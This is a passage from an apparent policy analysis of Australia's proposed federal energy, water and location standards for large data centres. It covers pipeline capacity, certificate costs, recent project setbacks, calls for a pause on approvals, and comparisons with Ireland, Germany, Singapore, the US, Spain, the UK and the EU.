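Developers have to choose sites and sign customers before they know what the Senate will pass. So far they have kept announcing projects, and the capacity of data centres planned but not yet open in Australia grew by almost a quarter between April and September 2026. Most of those projects are a long way from construction, so the standards could end up applying to much less capacity than is now planned.

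### What developers plan to build

The most useful count comes from an industry forecast that Data Centres Australia and the research firm DC Byte publish together twice a year. *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026), a post on the markets blog Second Order, sets out the October edition's figures, which measure the power available to computing equipment at the end of September. The last column applies the AEMC's suggested test, under which the renewable energy duty covers data centres that connect after the law begins.

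| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Change since April (GW) | Would the standards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 1.6 | +0.1 | Probably not |
| Under construction | 0.4 | +0.2 | Only to sites that connect after the law begins |
| Committed | 5.2 | +2.1 | To most large sites |
| Early stage | 21.2 | +2.9 | To large sites that go ahead |

A committed project has planning approval and financial backing (Information Age, *Data centre builders abandon Sydney*, 2026). The early-stage figure is the 26.8 GW pipeline minus the two firmer stages. Some early-stage projects have no finance, planning approval or grid connection, and IT Brief Australia noted that developers often announce them long before securing any of these.

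The forecast puts operating capacity at 3.9 GW by 2030, compared with 3.2 GW in the April edition of DC Byte's *Australian Data Centre Forecast Report*. Growth from 1.6 GW to 3.9 GW would add 2.3 GW, of which 0.4 GW is already under construction. The standards would therefore cover at most about 2.3 GW by 2030, or 9 per cent of the pipeline. The figure could be lower because some sites under construction may connect before the law begins, and some of the growth will come from additions to existing sites, which the law may exempt.

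The 30 MW threshold should make little difference to these totals. Only four operating data centres are larger than 100 MW, but the pipeline contains 52 of that size, including 24 in Victoria and 19 in New South Wales.

The largest proposal is the Western Downs Digital Park near Dalby in Queensland. Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, described a campus of four buildings with 1.44 GW of computing capacity, almost as much as all of the country's operating data centres combined. Zerra DC is developing it with Macquarie Capital and Australian Data Centres, which is backed by the property group Dexus. Anthropic signed lease papers for the first stage in September and hopes to start using it in 2027. If the law began in mid-2027, whether that stage had to comply could depend on a difference of a few months in timing.

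pv magazine Australia's *Australia’s data centre capacity forecast to pass 5000 MW by 2029-30* lists A$20 billion of announced spending by Amazon in Sydney and Melbourne, and A$5 billion by Microsoft. OpenAI has agreed to be the first customer of a proposed data centre in Western Sydney, according to Michael West Media's *‘Hit pause’* (2026). Actual spending is more modest. The Victorian Government put the industry's capital spending in its state at A$5.8 billion last year, in a market of more than 50 sites.

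Matt Kean, who chairs the Climate Change Authority, the federal government's climate adviser, spoke of A$120 billion in the pipeline nationwide. The bank Westpac estimates A$155 billion over the next decade, but RLB, a construction consultancy, notes that this includes the energy infrastructure. At about A$17 million per megawatt, A$120 billion would build 7 GW, while the whole 26.8 GW pipeline would cost around A$450 billion. Even the people promoting this investment therefore seem to expect that most of the pipeline won't be built.

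### What compliance would cost

The figure of A$17 million per megawatt comes from Deloitte's *Digital infrastructure for the AI age* (2026), which estimated that Australia could add 3.1 GW of computing capacity for A$52 billion. The A$52 billion includes a subsea cable, so it slightly overstates the cost of the data centres. An industry forecast from 2024, quoted in Influencing's *Investment in Australian data centre capacity is empowering innovation jobs essential services*, implies about A$15 million per megawatt.

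With its 100 MW connection and a PUE of 1.25, the example facility can power about 80 MW of computing equipment. It would cost about A$1.3 billion to build, based on Deloitte's figure. The table compares that with the cost of buying certificates to match all the electricity the facility uses. The third column shows what 15 years of payments are worth today, discounted at 7 per cent a year.

| Certificate price | Cost a year | Value of 15 years' payments | Share of construction cost |
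|---|---|---|---|
| A$10 | A$6.1 million | A$56 million | 4% |
| A$40 | A$24.5 million | A$223 million | 17% |
| A$65 | A$39.9 million | A$363 million | 27% |

Nobody yet knows which row is closest. REGOs have barely traded, and the low LGC prices for much of 2026 reflect surplus certificates from existing wind and solar farms, which data centres could not use. The A$65 row is a useful upper reference because buyers have been paying roughly that much for each LGC they fail to surrender.

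The AEMC told ministers that the certificate duty's additional effect on data centre investment "would be marginal". It reasoned that the duty would resemble the Renewable Energy Target, under which data centre investment has continued. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the new duty could cover all of a data centre's consumption. The target requires certificates for less than a fifth of the electricity that Australia's grids deliver, and retailers spread the cost across nearly all their customers.

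The AEMC is probably right if certificates cost A$10 each, but at A$40 the cost is too large to call marginal, at least for a company that owns only the building and rents out the space. The cost matters less to a company that also buys the servers, because AI chips can cost more than the data centre that houses them. The two studies Hannam reported in December support the AEMC's view, since they found only marginal costs for developers, but the certificate price is still uncertain.

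Some operators already pay for renewables voluntarily. According to W.Media's *New investment in Australian Data Centre capacity forecast to top $26 billion*, which covered a 2024 industry-commissioned report, the major operators and their customers had committed to match all their power use with renewable energy by 2030. For an operator that planned to buy from new wind and solar farms, the duty would make that plan a legal requirement and add little cost. An operator with a long contract to buy from an existing farm could pay twice, once under that contract and again for certificates from a new farm. The AEMC suggests a transition partly to prevent this.

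Smaller companies would probably find the duty harder to meet. The AEMC found that hyperscale companies and other large operators can often contract directly with generators, while smaller ones may depend on the renewable products their retailer sells. The smaller companies would have less choice of supplier and less power to bargain over price.

The AEMC expects the firm contract duty to have little effect on investment, but did not estimate the duty's cost in dollars. It describes the cost of registering with AEMO as marginal. The New South Wales upgrade fee, a one-off A$20 million, would add about 1.5 per cent to the example facility's construction cost.

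### Waiting for the rules

Delay could cost an owner more than certificates. If the example facility stood idle after its owner had spent the full A$1.3 billion, financing at 7 per cent would cost nearly A$8 million a month. One idle month would cost more than a year of certificates at A$10, and three would cost almost as much as a year of certificates at A$40. A developer that waits before starting construction loses much less, but it may lose its customer to a competitor.

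Data centre companies told the AEMC that they prefer incentives to prescriptive regulation, and warned that a prescriptive or unclear approach could make Australia less attractive. The AEMC's design deals fairly well with the concern about prescriptive rules, because owners could choose how to comply, but only Parliament can deal with the uncertainty.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, similarly told the federal consultation that investment would increasingly go to other countries without "a clear and nationally consistent regulatory environment", The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026) reported. This argument favours settled national rules, which Albanese has promised. But the council also wants state and local planners to keep assessing projects, with no separate federal process. Both would be possible if the Commonwealth set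 the standards and the states checked compliance as part of their existing approvals.

Kean also wants clear rules, including on renewable energy and water. In a speech covered in The Queenslander's *Australia should 'roll out red carpet' for data centres* (2026), he called on governments to remove "red tape, green tape" and unnecessary compliance costs. He fears that regulation has fallen behind the market and is already a barrier to investment. His speech is a reason to doubt that every environmental duty deters developers, although he gave no example of a project lost to unclear rules.

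Foreign investors have a particular problem with timing. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* explains that a developer generally has 12 months to start operating a data centre after the government approves it as a national security business, though the treasurer can extend this to 24. Larger data centres take 18 to 36 months to build, so a developer may have to ask for changes to its approval during construction, possibly just as the new standards take effect.

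The standards could also save time if governments let compliant projects move faster. The March Expectations already promise priority to projects that match them closely, and New South Wales offers quicker planning to developers that address its guidelines. On the earlier figures, opening three months sooner would nearly pay for a year of certificates, even at A$40. Mallesons thinks investors value predictability as much as speed, and suggests that the federal government guide investors through the states' different processes.

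Local approval can take longer than federal approval. The Western Downs project passed its federal environmental check on 25 November, 58 days after the process began. The regulator decided that the project was unlikely to have a significant impact on matters such as threatened species, so it needs no further federal environmental assessment. The local council has had the development application since 16 August and has no deadline for a decision. It has reportedly received 598 public submissions. A federal promise of faster treatment would have done little for this developer.

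### What has happened to projects since July

The best-known setback since Albanese's speech is in Melbourne. NEXTDC told investors on 21 October, in *M3 Melbourne Power Delay and Revised FY27 Guidance* (2026), that its M3 data centre would wait longer for more grid power because Jemena, the local electricity distributor, had suspended work on the power lines that supply the site. Jemena cited community opposition, safety concerns and the local council's refusal to consent while consultation continued. It does not expect to resume work before February 2027.

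NEXTDC cut its revenue forecast for the financial year by about A$140 million. It also cut planned capital spending by A$750 million, to between A$4.5 billion and A$5 billion, and paused projects that had no customer contracts. Its shares fell 41.7 per cent in a day, according to *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value* (Ganglani, 2026). The company is still building the data halls, and its customer's contract remains in place.

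NEXTDC did not blame the planned federal standards. Its next expansion at M3 was also waiting for a state planning decision, which the company now expects in 2027, after Victoria's November election. Later increases in power supply depend on new transformers at a transmission substation.

Two other companies changed their fundraising plans in October. Firmus, an Australian AI data centre company, cancelled its share market listing and said it would raise money privately. Ganglani reported that investors were worried about Firmus's debt and lack of a construction record. AirTrunk postponed the Singapore listing of a property trust during a fall in AI-related shares that also hit companies in the United States and South Korea. Neither decision cancelled a data centre, and the reported reasons did not involve the standards.

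Other evidence suggests that investment is growing. Capacity under construction doubled between April and September, and committed capacity rose by two-thirds. Spending on communications and media equipment nearly tripled in the September quarter, according to official figures cited by Sean. That category is broader than data centres, and companies would have ordered much of the equipment before July. The April-to-September figures also cover more than three months before Albanese's announcement. They show that investment did not collapse after it, but it is too early to tell whether investment would have grown faster without the plan.

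The clearest change is in where developers want to build. Sydney's pipeline shrank from 11.4 GW to 7.8 GW, while Melbourne's grew from 9.0 GW to 10.7 GW. The pipeline in the rest of the country grew from 1.2 GW to 8.3 GW, with major new projects in regional Queensland, South Australia, Western Australia and Tasmania. Western Downs accounts for part of that increase.

Data Centres Australia blames Sydney's decline on a shortage of power, less certain approval times and recent policies. The federal plan is an unlikely cause, because it would apply equally in Melbourne. New South Wales's own proposals are a more plausible cause. The state published its planned bond and upgrade fee in August, and the bond is partly meant to discourage speculative applications. Sydney's early-stage projects fell by 4.4 GW, partly because some advanced to the committed stage. If many of the others were duplicates,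 the policy would have succeeded in removing them, and the state would have lost little real investment.

Melbourne's lead may not last. Victoria has applied stricter rules to new applications since 23 September, and the state's councils have asked for a moratorium. The next industry forecast, due around April 2027, should show whether developers have responded to those changes or to the federal bill.

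Queensland could also gain if its data centres receive easier energy rules through the exception for state-owned power companies. But the Western Downs project is poor evidence of that, because the council received the application ten days before National Cabinet met and before Bowen described the exception. The Queensland government's objections were already public and may have encouraged the developer, but neither Anthropic's lease nor the federal approval shows that they did.

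### Competition from other countries

The standards are more likely to drive away training centres than ordinary cloud services. A developer that leaves Australia could still serve AI companies, which can train models in almost any country with enough power and chips. Banks, government agencies and people who need quick responses have stronger reasons to use computing nearby.

Deloitte names Singapore, Malaysia, Japan and India as emerging rivals in the region. Thailand attracted US$16.1 billion for 28 projects in the first half of 2025. Deloitte expects the building boom to last only two or three years. It estimates that becoming a regional hub would add A$134 billion to Australia's economy by 2050, in today's value, assuming the 3.1 GW of extra capacity goes ahead and raises productivity across the economy. If the standards stopped a few projects, the loss would depend on how much of that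 productivity gain requires data centres in Australia, since Australian businesses can also use AI that runs overseas.

*Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, an opinion article published in The Strategist in March 2026, argued that blocking data centres would only move them to countries "with less interest in safety and democratic values". It also argued that, because AI chips are scarce, building in Australia would displace dirtier data centres elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a rule so strict that companies leave, but it is less persuasive against a certificate duty equal to a few per cent of construction costs. The environmental benefit also depends on Australian data centres running on additional clean power, which the duty is meant to secure.

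The same article identified copyright as another barrier. Australian law has no broad exemption letting companies train AI on publicly available material. The article argued that AI companies could afford an Australian licence but fear that paying for one would weaken their legal position in the United States. Mallesons warns that an acceptable licensing system could take years to develop. Copyright could matter more than the price of certificates to a company choosing where to train models, so a developer's decision to go elsewhere would not by itself show that energy rules caused it.

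Data Centres Australia has an interest in presenting the country as a good place to build. A report it commissioned, released on the day of National Cabinet's August meeting, ranked Australia first in the Asia-Pacific as a place to run AI sustainably. According to Information Age, the report argued that technology companies face growing pressure to cut emissions from the electricity they buy, and that few countries in the region can offer low-emissions computing on a large scale this decade.

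Even allowing for possible sponsor bias, that finding weakens the claim that a renewable energy requirement must drive investors away. If customers want clean computing, a credible legal standard could help Australian data centres sell it. That advantage would disappear if the grid could not supply new sites on time, or if an exception let so many of them run on coal that buyers stopped believing the computing was clean.

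Data centres that stay would bring new investment in generation. Deloitte calculated that its extra 3.1 GW of computing would come with 3.7 GW of clean energy. At 70 per cent of capacity, the computing would use about 19 TWh a year, while 3.7 GW of wind would produce only about 11 TWh. Matching all of that use would take about 6.2 GW of wind, and more once cooling is included. The standards could therefore shift some spending from data centres to wind farms, solar farms and batteries without reducing total investment. Data centre owners would bear more of the cost, and other companies would receive much of the money.

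### The case for pausing approvals

Some critics think the government is risking too much by letting developers continue before the law exists. The day after Albanese's speech, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called for a halt on new approvals until rules were in place. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens senator who chairs a parliamentary inquiry into AI data centres, wanted to pause approval and construction of new "mega" sites. Greenpeace Australia Pacific sought a moratorium on approvals and construction, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026).

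Their concern is reasonable, because exempting early projects would give developers an incentive to hurry. How much electricity use would be exempt depends on the cut-off. Under the AEMC's test, only sites connected before the law began would be exempt. Even if all 0.4 GW now under construction met that deadline, those sites would use about 2.5 TWh a year at 70 per cent of capacity. If Parliament instead exempted every project that already had planning approval, the 5.2 GW of committed capacity could be exempt too. At the same rate, it would use about 32 TWh a year, nearly as much as AEMO's central forecast for all data centres in the NEM in 2036.

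If the government announced early that the energy duties will apply to every large site connecting after the law begins, it would therefore achieve much of what a pause would, without stopping construction. Developers could include the cost of the duties in their contracts now. The government could even set the cut-off for connections at the date of Albanese's speech, since developers have known about the plan since then, but the AEMC advises against retrospective duties.

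A cut-off date works less well for water and location. An owner can buy more certificates after opening, but cannot move the building, and replacing its cooling system would be expensive. Regulators may also miss the combined effect of several projects that look acceptable one at a time. Climate Control News' *Report identifies gaps in regulations* (2026) describes an analysis, released on 7 December, which found that existing rules give regulators limited ways to assess several large data centres drawing on the same electricity network or water supply. This gap is the best argument for a pause, but only in crowded areas such as Western Sydney and parts of Melbourne, because a remote site with ample water and its own grid capacity does not raise the same problem.

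A national pause would also stop projects that would meet the standards. If it lasted until the law passed, it could run for a year or more, because the government does not control the Senate. Developers would keep paying for land, staff and equipment orders, and some would take their customers overseas. States could avoid much of that cost by letting developers build immediately if they accept the expected federal energy and water requirements as conditions of approval.

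Critics have suggested less drastic measures too. Adam Bandt, who leads the Australian Conservation Foundation, wants the law to make developers build the renewable energy and water recycling that their sites need. David Pocock, an independent senator, proposed a 5 per cent levy on data centres, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated would raise A$500 million by 2030. A levy could compensate communities, but it would add electricity generation only if the government spent the money on that.

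Parliament has not settled the argument. In mid-October, a federal inquiry was still examining the benefits and risks of data centres. In New South Wales, utilities called for limits on data centres in submissions to a state inquiry. Their call carries weight because they would have to supply the sites, but it is not a finding of the inquiry.

The events in Melbourne suggest that proceeding without public support is risky for developers too. NEXTDC's delay cut one year's expected revenue by A$140 million, more than the example facility would pay for five years of certificates at A$40. Residents might still have opposed Jemena's power lines if federal standards had been in place. But if developers could show that a new data centre would not raise local power bills or use scarce drinking water, they would have a better chance of building it on time.

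## How the plan compares with other countries' rules

Whether the standards would drive developers away depends partly on the rules they would face elsewhere. Ireland's rules are the closest to Australia's plan because they include requirements on new renewable generation, firm capacity and location. Most other governments have adopted only some of these requirements. For example, Germany requires renewable electricity but no backup capacity, while Texas makes large sites cut their demand in an emergency but lets them buy any kind of power.

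The AEMC summarised foreign rules for ministers in July 2026, after talking to some of the regulators. It found that regulators tend to prefer incentives, or the threat of being first to lose power, to detailed mandates. Some also offer earlier connections in return for conditions that developers in a hurry will accept. Albanese promised a duty to match all consumption with new renewable generation, which would be stricter than any renewable rule in the AEMC's summary.

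### Why Ireland stopped connecting data centres

Data centres used 5 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The 2024 share is already higher than the 19 per cent or so that Oxford Economics Australia expects in New South Wales and Victoria in 2036. Irish data centres used 9.4 TWh in 2025, nearly twice as much as those in Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), on a grid about a quarter of the size.

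*Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), the law firm Matheson's guide to the current rules, puts 97 per cent of Ireland's data centres in Dublin. The broadcaster RTÉ, citing documents from EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, reported that data centres had used up the capacity of a new substation in west Dublin before it was finished.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told network companies to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU never formally banned new connections and said a moratorium would be inappropriate. But according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, its criteria were so strict that they had the same effect as a ban.

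The freeze had stopped developers from meeting customers' continuing demand for space. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Large Energy User / Data Centre Grid Connection Policy* reported that only 1.3 per cent of Irish data centre capacity was vacant, and that customers had already leased 94 per cent of the capacity under construction.

### What a new Irish data centre must supply

The CRU replaced the freeze with conditions on 12 December 2025. They apply to connections of 1 megavolt-ampere (MVA) or more, which is roughly 1 megawatt (MW) for a data centre, so they cover far smaller sites than Australia's rules would under the consultation paper's 30 MW threshold. Developers also cannot split a large project to qualify for the easier rules on small ones, a practice that Australia's draft thresholds might allow.

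In Ireland, a data centre of 10 MVA or more must have new generation or storage, on site or nearby on the network, that can cover its whole connection. Smaller sites need a generator on their own side of the meter. EirGrid discounts each plant's capacity for reliability, much as the AER would under the AEMC's advice. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (May 2026) gives a case in which a 30 MVA data centre needs about 34.8 MW of generation. At that ratio, the example facility would need 116 MW. Its contracts with wind or solar farms would reduce that figure only by a discounted amount.

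The AEMC's proposed duty to hold firm contracts would be looser than Ireland's rule. An Australian owner could meet part of it with financial contracts, and the supporting plant could be far from the data centre. In Ireland, somebody has to build the plant, connect it separately and trade its output in the wholesale market before the data centre can draw power. If the site grows in stages, the plant's capacity has to grow with it. Several data centres can share one plant, which should help smaller projects.

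Ireland's approach leaves little doubt that the capacity exists, but it makes every data centre depend on a second construction project and makes that project harder to finance. Ireland has a capacity market, which pays power stations for being available. New plants can normally win ten-year contracts, but a plant tied to a data centre can bid for only one year at a time. Matheson regards this as a disadvantage. EirGrid explains that the limit avoids a long commitment to a plant whose data centre never opens. The limit therefore shifts some of the risk from electricity customers to the plant's owner.

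Separately, a data centre must match at least 80 per cent of its yearly demand with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland, through a purchase contract or its own wind or solar farm. For the example facility, that is 490,560 MWh a year, or the output of 160 MW of wind at the 35 per cent capacity factor used earlier.

Ireland's definition of new generation is also narrower than the one the AEMC suggests. A wind farm that receives support under an existing government scheme does not count unless its owner has fully replaced the equipment, but the AEMC would count projects with federal underwriting contracts. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026) found that EirGrid's document is inconsistent on whether a planned Irish wind farm that already has a connection agreement can qualify.

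The Irish rule is looser than the AEMC's preferred design in one respect, because it compares totals for the whole year, with no separate peak and off-peak periods.

An Irish data centre could meet Albanese's definition of a net generator partly by burning gas. If the example facility matched 80 per cent of its demand with wind, it would be 122,640 MWh short each year. Its 116 MW backup plant could generate that amount by running at full power for about 12 per cent of the year. The site would then be responsible for as much energy entering the grid as it drew, but a fifth of that energy could come from fossil fuels.

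### Six years to comply, then the loss of capacity

Irish owners have six years after connecting to reach 80 per cent, and EirGrid first compares their renewable output with their demand in the seventh year. Until then, they have to show a credible plan and update it annually. At its normal load, the example facility would use about 3.7 TWh in the six years before that comparison (6 × 613,200 MWh).

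Ireland's six-year allowance is realistic for building a wind farm but generous compared with the Australian proposals. New South Wales allows three years, and under the AEMC's suggested transition an owner would have obligations to settle from the first year. Ireland's approach exposes other customers to more of the cost when data centres open before new renewable generation, although the backup plant should at least prevent a capacity shortage.

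If an owner fails the test, EirGrid may reduce the site's capacity "to the level that has been met" or terminate the connection agreement. The AEMC's July summary mentions only a reduction.

If wind farms covered 60 per cent of the example facility's demand in the seventh year, and EirGrid reduced the connection in proportion to the 80 per cent target, the site would keep 75 MW of its 100 MW. An Australian owner with the same shortfall of 122,640 MWh would pay about A$3.7 million under the AEMC's suggested penalty, assuming the earlier certificate price of A$15. That is small compared with losing a quarter of a A$1.3 billion data centre's capacity.

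The Irish penalty is a much stronger deterrent, but a regulator may hesitate to use it because tenants would suffer too. Matheson expects reductions to be temporary, although the CRU's decision does not specify this. A financial penalty works better for ordinary shortfalls because the regulator can apply it every year in proportion to the shortfall. Australia could reserve the power to cut a connection for owners that repeatedly fall short, as New South Wales has proposed.

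### What Ireland's experience shows so far

No data centre has yet faced the 80 per cent test. EirGrid takes about seven and a half months to prepare a connection offer, or up to 18 months if the associated generators are applying at the same time. Even a data centre that connected at the start of 2028 would not be assessed until it had figures for 2034. Australia will have to write its law without knowing whether Irish owners can comply or whether EirGrid will punish those that don't.

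The rule also misses most of the growth that Ireland expects over the next decade. The CRU cites a forecast that data centre consumption will rise from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034. That forecast is based on demand already under contract, and applications made before 12 December 2025 remain under the old rules, so data centres could add this 5.2 TWh without having to pay for new renewables. Australia would repeat this mistake if Parliament exempted every project with planning approval.

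Location is the tightest limit on new Irish projects. EirGrid will not process an application in a constrained area, and it considers the whole Greater Dublin region constrained for large data centres. Mason Hayes & Curran reported there may be room for 150 to 300 MW in total around Galway, Limerick and Cork, enough for at most three sites the size of the example facility. Many of the suitable connection points also need refurbishment and are unlikely to take new customers before the mid-2030s.

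Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) reports early findings from the network companies that suggest potential demand from developers for another 5.8 GW in the medium term. The available 300 MW would meet about 5 per cent of this. Most developers cannot get a connection at all, so the cost of renewable power does not matter to them yet.

An American company chose County Mayo, in the west of Ireland, for a data centre because the grid around Dublin was short of capacity. It lost its planning permission in September over climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Australian planners who hope to steer projects to the Hunter or the Riverina should expect some of the same objections.

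The industry's complaints in Ireland are mainly about grid connections. In October, a lobbyist said delays were deterring investors and argued that the government could solve the problems with the "stroke of a pen" (*Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, The Irish Times, 2026). The government could change a rule that quickly, but Dublin would still need more substations.

Ireland's government wants more data centres. In January 2026 it published a plan to place very large electricity users near renewable generation, including in "green energy parks", mostly from 2030. The CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, also thinks the state should plan where the industry grows, because connection rules can only be used to accept or reject the sites that developers propose. That view supports including land use in Australia's national framework.

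Environmental groups have asked the courts to overturn the new rules. They argue that the CRU broke Irish and European law and that the rules would make the country dependent on expensive, high-emitting gas for years (ClientEarth, *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). The High Court began hearing the challenge in November (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU's lawyers denied any breach and argued that its main role is to protect the security of the electricity supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

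No ruling had appeared by early December. EirGrid has warned developers that it may have to change its process after the judgment and that they proceed at their own risk until then, so investors face uncertainty even though the duty exists in law.

The groups have identified a real weakness. The backup plant must be able to run for unlimited hours, apart from maintenance, and the 80 per cent rule doesn't apply in full until the seventh year. Australia's firm contract duty could have the same weakness if the government let gas count and gave owners several years to find renewables. The AEMC's certificate duty would reduce the harm if it started when the data centre did.

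### Renewable rules in Germany and Singapore

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 applies to data centres with connected loads as low as 300 kW, including existing ones. According to the AEMC's summary, operators must get at least 50 per cent of their electricity from unsubsidised renewable sources, rising to 100 per cent from 2027. The example facility would need 306,600 MWh of renewable electricity a year to meet the 50 per cent requirement and 613,200 MWh to meet the 100 per cent requirement.

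The increase may not last. Germany's governing coalition agreed in 2025 to cut the Act back to what EU law requires, which does not include a minimum renewable share for data centres.

A rule requiring 100 per cent unsubsidised renewables may lead to less new generation than Ireland's 80 per cent rule, because data centres can comply by buying power from existing plants. German wind farms, for example, generally receive support for 20 years, so one that opened in 2005 can now sell unsubsidised power. Ireland counts only new generation, as the AEMC's scheme would.

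Germany's rules for existing data centres go further than Australia's proposals. Germany applies a renewable energy duty to the whole industry, but existing sites can meet it more easily because they can buy power from old wind farms. If Australia required existing data centres to pay for new generation, their owners would have a stronger complaint about retrospective costs than German owners do.

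Singapore's government decides how much data centre capacity developers can add. The AEMC reports that under the government's latest call for applications, new data centres must get at least 50 per cent of their yearly energy from approved low-carbon sources. These include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and new types of fuel cell. Singapore has little room for wind or solar farms, so it has had to accept fuels that cost much more than Australian wind power.

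Singapore largely stopped approving data centres between 2019 and 2022, and developers built heavily across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where land and power were easier to obtain. This is some of the best evidence that strict rules can move data centres instead of preventing them. But Singapore withheld permission to build, which is very different from adding a few per cent to the cost. Johor is also close enough to Singapore to serve many of the same customers, and no foreign competitor is that close to Sydney.

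### Cutting demand in Texas and the eastern United States

Texas does not require data centres to buy renewable power. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, requires new sites of 75 MW or more to accept cuts to their supply or switch to backup generation when the grid is short of power. The AEMC notes that the rule applies to every site above the threshold, whatever its business model.

This challenges the AEMC's view that a general duty to provide flexible demand would be too hard to design. A co-location provider in Texas doesn't need to pause its tenants' computing if it has generators that can run instead. But the two positions are closer than they seem, because the Texas duty applies only when the power system is in trouble, and the AEMC also supports emergency directions. Neither would make data centres reduce demand on an evening when electricity is expensive but there is no emergency.

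The requirement has not obviously deterred developers. By the end of 2025, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked ERCOT for more than 200 GW of connections. Many of these requests are surely speculative, as in Australia, so the total is a better measure of developers' interest than of what they will build. Texas also offers cheap land and fast connections, which may matter more to developers than occasional power cuts.

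PJM runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern US states, including Virginia, where 60 data centres disconnected at once in 2024. Under a proposal that the AEMC calls "Connect and Manage", sites above 50 MW could connect without bringing new generation or offering flexible demand, but they would then face early power cuts during a shortage. The AEMC's similar idea is to disconnect data centres that lack enough firm contracts before other users, but it also includes a financial penalty.

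Recent price rises in PJM help explain why regulators want data centres to bring supply with them. PJM paid power stations about US$29 per megawatt per day to be available in the year to mid-2025 and about US$270 the following year, and the price then reached a cap of about US$329. PJM's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of that cost even if data centres never cause a blackout. The NEM has no equivalent capacity payment, but a similar shortage would raise its wholesale prices.

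In July 2026, New York's governor announced a one-year halt to construction of new data centres that use 50 MW or more, to give regulators time to write standards, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia data centres to become ‘net-generators’ under proposed reforms*. The halt could show whether developers wait for settled rules or move to another state. Its results would be a better guide to a pause in one Australian state than to a national one, since developers can easily move to Pennsylvania or New Jersey.

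### Connection queues in Spain and the United Kingdom

Spain and the United Kingdom have focused on which data centres should connect first. A draft Spanish decree would give priority to connection requests that include renewable energy, according to the AEMC. Such an incentive costs the government little and could work well where the queue is long, but it would do much less where developers can already connect quickly.

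In July, the UK government was considering whether to require data centres to offer a minimum amount of flexible demand as a condition of connecting. The energy regulator, Ofgem, opened a separate consultation that month. Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms* (2026) includes a commitment fee and milestones that projects must meet to stay in the queue. The fee and milestones are meant to remove speculative projects, as is the New South Wales bond.

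The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem intended to decide later in 2026, according to *Demand connections reform* (2026) by the law firm Burges Salmon. Neither proposal would make a data centre pay for new renewable generation.

### Reporting and water rules

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, renewable power and reuse of waste heat. They must also report how much of the water was drinkable. The European Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

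In 2025, the Commission said it would follow the reporting scheme with a rating system and work on minimum performance standards. Those standards will need to consider energy and water together. Germany's Act, as passed, requires data centres opening from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years, but sets no limit on WUE. The PUE requirement is stricter on energy than the New South Wales guidelines, and could encourage some owners to evaporate more water.

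None of the national energy rules described here caps how much water a data centre can use. Some of the toughest water rules are local. Marana, a desert town in Arizona, will not supply its drinking water for data centre cooling. The Concerned Waterways Alliance wants a similar ban in Victoria.

The New South Wales guidelines are unusual in capping both power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE), so they are a better model for Australia's federal water standards than any of the foreign energy laws.

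### The rules side by side

The table compares the main requirements. The entries for Singapore, the American grids, Spain and the United Kingdom are based on the AEMC's July summary. A dash means the summary or rule contains no requirement on that subject.

| Place | In force or proposed | Size threshold | Renewable share | New generation required | Same-region supply | Firm capacity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
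| Australia (federal plan) | Promised, not law | 30 MW proposed | 100% promised | Yes | Same state, with an opt-out | Contracts, on AEMC advice | Minimise use, no figure |
| Ireland | In force, under court challenge | 1 MVA | 80% in seventh year | Yes | Within Ireland | New plant to cover the connection | EU reporting |
| Germany | In force | 300 kW | 50%, then 100% from 2027 unless amended | – | – | – | EU reporting |
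| Singapore | Condition for new capacity | – | 50% from low-carbon sources | – | – | – | – |
| Texas | In force | 75 MW | – | – | – | Emergency cuts or backup generation | – |
| PJM | Proposed | 50 MW | – | Optional, to avoid early cuts | – | New generation or flexible demand | – |
| Spain | Draft | – | Priority for renewable use | – | – | – | EU reporting |
| United Kingdom | Under consideration | – | – | – | – | Minimum flexible demand | – |
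| European Union | In force | 500 kW of computing | Reported, no minimum | – | – | – | Yearly reporting |

Australia's row looks the most ambitious, but it is the only one that consists mostly of promises and advice not yet in any bill. For example, if the exception for state-owned power companies removed the certificate duty, "100%" would no longer be accurate for every data centre.

### Whether Australia would be first

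w.media's *Australian Government to mandate national rules for AI data centres* quoted Albanese as saying Australia would be the first country to "bring these issues into a single, national framework". Pinsent Masons took "these issues" to mean the location, energy and water obligations of data centres. The Next Web's *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* rejected the claim, pointing out that the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and created an office to run it.

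The AI Act is a weak counterexample to the narrower claim. It regulates AI systems and the companies that develop them, but does not set rules for where data centres are built, how they match their electricity use or how much water they can evaporate. The Act is more relevant if Albanese's claim also covered the conditions for AI training, because it already places safety and copyright duties on developers.

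Ireland is a better comparison because its connection policy covers energy and location nationwide, and its first conditions took effect while Australia's expectations were still voluntary. The policy has no water requirement, although a separate EU rule requires data centres to report their water use. Germany's Act also has no water requirement of its own and does not regulate where data centres are built.

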